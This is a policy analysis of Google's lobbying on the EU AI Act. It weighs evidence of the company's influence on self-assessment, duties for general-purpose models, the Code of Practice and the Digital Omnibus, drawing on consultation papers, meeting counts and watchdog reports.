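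The Directive offers almost nothing to a rejected job applicant, because discrimination alone is not a kind of damage it covers. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission published in September 2022 for fault-based claims, might have helped her. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant must rely on discrimination law and national liability rules.

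The rules are taking effect in nearly the reverse of the order Google preferred. The new product liability rules start this month, a year before the AI Act's requirements for the hiring software and about 20 months before those for the tumour software. Google's order made some sense while the Act's documentation duties seemed close. After the Omnibus postponed those duties, waiting to change the liability rules would have left injured people without the documentation or an easier way to prove their claims until at least 2028.

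### Evidence of influence

An adopted rule that resembles one of Google's requests is weak evidence of Google's influence if the Commission already favoured the rule or many others asked for it. Both conditions apply to assessment through sectoral procedures, which was already in the White Paper and was a common request among businesses.

DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, sent the Commission a paper on 12 June that closely matches Google's requests. It wanted AI requirements in existing conformity assessments, self-assessment for any new checks, and a definition of high risk that considered both the likelihood of harm and the benefits lost by not using AI. Like Google, it suggested certifying a company's processes instead of each product. It differed somewhat on liability, accepting that strict liability might be possible in specific high-risk cases. Google was a member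 of the association, so the two papers are not independent. But the association also represented many other companies, so the shared requests cannot be credited to Google alone.

The change to the definition has an even more obvious alternative explanation. DIGITALEUROPE recommended the definition of AI used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the final wording of Article 3(1) closely follows a later version of that definition. The Commission's 2021 proposal still listed statistics and optimisation as AI techniques, which it probably would not have done if Google's complaint had been decisive. Parliament and the Council made the change later, under pressure from many sides.

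If Google's submission influenced the law, it most likely did so on self-assessment for Annex III uses, because the Commission changed its position on this after the consultation. Others also put pressure on the Commission. ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020), from an American think tank, warned that a restrictive assessment framework would further weaken Europe's position in AI. In the memorandum attached to the 2021 proposal, the Commission reported that more than half of those who gave a view on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured combining self-assessment beforehand with enforcement afterwards. It also gave a practical reason for its choice, which was that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate. Business responses as a group may well have affected the decision, but this evidence does not show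 how much Google's contributed.

The evidence behind the impact assessment has the same limit. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), outside consultants commissioned by the Commission, analysed 6,667 free-text answers and screened 408 position papers from the consultation for their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They grouped the responses by type of stakeholder, which is useful for comparing businesses with NGOs but poorly suited to tracing one company's effect. Even a citation of Google's paper in the study or the impact assessment would show only that somebody had read it. Establishing influence would require evidence that officials changed a provision because of Google's argument, such as successive drafts with notes explaining the change.

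## Google's later lobbying and how critics read it

Critics have written much more about Google's later lobbying than about the May 2020 submission. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published two long reports on the AI Act in 2023, and neither discusses the submission.

The most closely related criticism concerns a closed meeting in March 2021, ten months after Google filed its submission. A German news site obtained the minutes and described them in *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination*. Commission officials had asked how to divide duties between the companies that provide AI and those that use it. Google's lobbyists replied that users should "bear the obligation not to discriminate" and make sure they understood the systems they used. According to the article, Google had made similar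 remarks in reply to an unnamed Commission consultation. This was plausibly the White Paper consultation, because Google had warned there that expanding liability would hold back innovation, and its lobbyists repeated that warning in the meeting.

Google told the site that companies, governments and other organisations had a clear responsibility not to build technology that could discriminate. This statement is compatible with the minutes, because builders and users can both have duties. But in the published passages, the lobbyists proposed a legal obligation only for users.

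Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) also refers to "previous research" showing that, while the Commission was drafting the Act, large technology companies lobbied for self-assessment and used an expert group dominated by industry. It does not name that research, but the part about the expert group matches EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). The Commission set up the group in 2018 to advise on AI ethics and investment. Of its 56 members, 26 represented business interests and six represented civil society. Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the EU's recommendations, and a trade unionist in the group recalled that the other members refused. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* mentions the proposal but not the refusal.

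Industry had more success opposing bans, at least at first. Thomas Metzinger, the ethicist who led the group's work on "red lines", told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to leave if the document called any use of AI "non-negotiable". The red lines disappeared from the document, but the Commission proposed four bans in 2021.

Andrea Renda, lead author of the consultants' study behind the Commission's impact assessment, was also in the expert group. At the time he held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. He said Google had played no part in his selection and had never interfered with his work. The funding is a good reason to check the study's reasoning, but it does not show that Google shaped the study.

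Schyns reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta told the Commission in private meetings that their corporate principles showed they could conduct "robust self-assessment" of high-risk systems. Google had also asked for self-assessment publicly in 2019 and 2020, so its private lobbying on this point largely continued its public position.

Another criticism in the CEO report concerns Google's first request in 2020, for a narrower definition of AI. Joanna Bryson, a professor who studies AI ethics, objected that the Council's narrower definition would make it too easy to argue in court that a system fell outside the Act. She said Google had long advanced exactly this position. She is right about Google's position, but the US government also complained to the Council that the definition was "over-inclusive".

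### Who answers for a general-purpose model

The main dispute soon moved to general-purpose AI, which the White Paper had not dealt with separately. Google's position grew out of its recommendations paper, where it argued that the organisation deploying an AI application should assess its risks before launch, "since only they know the intended context of its use". Google said the supplier of a multipurpose component could explain how it was built and give guidance on its limits in foreseen uses, but could not assess the risk because it could not verify what customers did with the component.

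Suppose a software company uses one of Google's language models to build a program that ranks job applicants, then sells the program to the clothing chain. Google may not know that anyone is using the model for hiring, let alone for which jobs, so someone closer to the hiring has to judge how the program's mistakes would affect applicants. The argument is sound to that extent, but two companies are downstream of Google here. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider of the ranking program, and the clothing chain is only its deployer.

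The Commission's 2021 proposal already placed most of the burden downstream. Council minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". Mozilla (2022) explained in a policy brief that, as a result, whoever adapted a general-purpose system to a specific purpose would take on all the responsibilities of a provider under Article 28.

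In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed requirements for the original developers too. Google opposed them. It was therefore defending the Commission's text rather than seeking a new exemption, and CEO's talk of "carve-outs" obscures this. But the French requirements were lighter than those for high-risk AI and relied on self-assessment, which Google had recommended in 2020. Since no outside assessor would have checked its models, Google was objecting in 2022 to having the duties at all.

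Marian Croak, the Google vice-president in charge of responsible AI, presented the company's position in April 2022 at a Google-sponsored Politico conference. Two of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, also took part. Croak said that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" needed to be "better distinguished". According to Schyns, she meant that only companies adapting a model for a high-risk task should have to comply with the high-risk rules.

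On 11 July 2022, Google gave the Commission a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) later obtained through a freedom of information request. In it, Google wrote that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", and that the Act's rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google's argument is strongest on human oversight, because the developer of a language model cannot appoint the person who reviews the job applications a clothing chain rejects. It is weakest on data governance, because only the developer chose the training data.

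Critics focused on what downstream companies could not do. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, a responsible AI group, that making these systems comply could be too much for small businesses and might even be impossible. For example, if Google's model had learned to associate engineering with men, a software company using it could test its own program for bias, adjust the model or filter the results. But the company could not inspect the original training data or retrain the model from scratch, and its tests might miss the problem.

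Mozilla argued that neither the original developer nor the company adapting the model could carry the key obligations alone, and that developers had to address some risks in the design. This seems the best answer to Google, because it accepts that the downstream company knows how the model will be used while holding the developer responsible for what only the developer knows. The AI Now Institute and more than 50 other signatories of a policy brief likewise argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and must not be exempt.

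The dispute also weakened Google's 2020 argument that stricter rules would hurt small companies most. In September 2022 BSA, a software trade group that Microsoft founded, circulated a letter against regulating general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of his network's members to sign. The alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small firms. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, did sign. Small companies that develop their own models have different interests from those that build on another company's, so neither association speaks for all small companies.

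OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in 2023 Parliament proposed binding duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build applications. Google still wanted rules tied to use. In an October position paper, Google (2023) asked negotiators to reject a proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale" and to confine regulation to general-purpose systems used in high-risk applications. It separately called for the Commission to write a code of practice with industry and AI experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report, *Byte by byte*, adds that Google compared the proposed approach to examining how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it. The comparison supports testing finished applications, but it doesn't excuse the supplier of a critical part, because a car manufacturer needs to know that the brakes work before fitting them.

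The final Act split the duties. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, tell companies building on the models about the models' capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

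These duties apply however the model is used, so Google lost its central argument. It also lost on copyright, where it had called disclosure rules "unnecessary and difficult to implement". However, a general-purpose model is not automatically high-risk. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The software company in the example must still carry out the self-assessment. It is entitled to documentation from Google but has no general right to make Google correct the model.

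### What the meeting counts show

Schyns drew on documents from freedom of information requests to the Commission and to Sweden's mission to the EU, records of meetings held by members of the European Parliament (MEPs), and interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts. The meeting records, collected on 16 January 2023, listed 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists.

| Type of lobbyist | Meetings with MEPs | Share |
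|---|---|---|
| Companies | 391 | 39% |
| Trade associations | 174 | 17% |
| Public bodies | 154 | 15% |
| Civil society | 130 | 13% |
| Academia and think tanks | 127 | 13% |
| Unspecified | 36 | 4% |

Companies and trade associations had 565 meetings, or 56% of the total. Google had 28, more than anyone else. The European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14. Google's meetings were less than 3% of the total, so the figures are better evidence of the weight of business as a whole than of Google's own weight.

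The meeting figures are also incomplete. Only the MEPs leading work on a law had to report their meetings, and some did so only after CEO contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group reported none. Assistants did not have to report meetings, although one told Schyns that successful lobbyists prefer to see assistants because assistants do the drafting. The real number of meetings is therefore higher, and the business share could be higher or lower.

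Access became more skewed toward business in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 further meetings with MEPs up to October, including 185 with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with business and 12 with civil society. Google again had the most, with ten.

CEO concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked. Its best evidence is the timing. MEPs reported 67 meetings in March 2023, when the lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Over the following months, Parliament replaced that proposal with lighter duties on foundation models. But Voss had immediately objected that the proposal would cover many activities that were not risky, and MEPs may have agreed with him regardless of Google's lobbying. Later that year, France pressed for weaker rules on these models to protect its start-up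 Mistral AI, with growing support from Germany.

A useful test of CEO's reading is its own forecast from February 2023, when Schyns called it "highly unlikely" that the negotiations would produce strict obligations for general-purpose AI and counted this as a victory for the technology giants. Ten months later, the negotiators agreed on binding duties. Whether these are strict is debatable, but the companies with the most meetings did not get the exemption they had sought.

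*Byte by byte* calls the exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk a "major win for Big Tech". It looks like a concession to industry, because negotiators agreed to it in principle even after Parliament's legal service had criticised an earlier draft. In this part of the report, CEO names Uber, Snap, Spotify and Microsoft but cites no document from Google.

In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) offers a different explanation for which ideas from the consultation survived. He coded 326 position papers from the 2020 consultation by theme, grouped them by emphasis, and compared the groups with the Act. Ideas expressed as rules, procedures and oversight duties matched the final text more closely than broad ethical or economic aims did. Lake attributes this to "institutional filtering", meaning that lawmakers can adopt only what they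 can turn into enforceable duties.

His method measures similarity of emphasis, and he acknowledges that it cannot show who influenced whom. Filtering also doesn't explain the choices that mattered most to Google. A duty to use an independent testing centre and a duty to assess one's own product are both easy to write into law, so there must have been another reason for choosing between them.

The records are thinnest where governments made such choices. The Council's member states do not have to publish their diplomats' meetings with lobbyists. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, helped send information requests to seven European governments about their contacts with large technology companies on AI. Many of the records they released were incomplete or heavily redacted. The published documents are therefore good evidence of what Google asked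 for, but they rarely show how an official or minister weighed the request.

### The Code of Practice

In 2023 Google asked for a code of practice as an alternative to broader rules. The Act made the Code a way for model developers to show that they meet their legal duties, and the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. In March 2025, lawmakers who had worked on the Act feared that the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from US technology companies and the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025).

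In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl similarly objected that companies had better access to the drafting than civil society, and that Google had cast doubt on whether it would take part. Civil society organisations also protested against leaving risk assessment solely to companies that build on the models. The report calls this a long-standing lobbying aim of large technology companies, which is accurate in Google's case.

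The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the 2 May deadline, which Euronews (2025) had expected it to miss. Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Kent Walker, who had also announced the 2020 submission, explained Google's decision in a post on 30 July. He thought the final version was better for Europe's economy than earlier drafts, but remained concerned that the Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". He was specifically worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

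Walker's reservations resemble Google's 2020 objections to the training data rules, which also cited copyright and the speed of deployment. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable where a rule requires publication, but weaker where a developer gives documents only to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential. Signing did not settle these disagreements, and it added little to Google's legal burden because the Act's duties bind the company whether it signs or not.

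### The Digital Omnibus

CEO and LobbyControl then compared the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act and other digital laws with the lobbying goals of US technology companies and found that the two corresponded, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. They also alleged that Google and Meta had engaged with far-right politicians as part of their lobbying. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks such allegations, invited both companies to respond.

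Like Google and its American rivals, some European technology companies wanted changes. A group of their chief executives met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in late April 2026. Within a week the EU institutions began moving towards a deal, and they reached a provisional one on 7 May. But according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*, industry lobbying does not fully explain the timing, because Germany had also been pushing for changes.

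Google also had a role in the technical standards, whose lateness was one of the official reasons for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), based on interviews with more than ten people active in the work, lists Google among the companies "deeply involved" in writing the standards. It accuses these companies of seeking permissive rules. This evidence does not show that Google caused the delay, but permissive standards would matter for hiring software, whose developers will assess themselves against them.

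The Irish Times (2026) asked the Commission for correspondence between Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital rules, and senior executives of Google, Meta and Amazon. Officials resisted at first and released the letters a year after the request, only after an appeal. The companies' letters might show more about what they wanted in this period.
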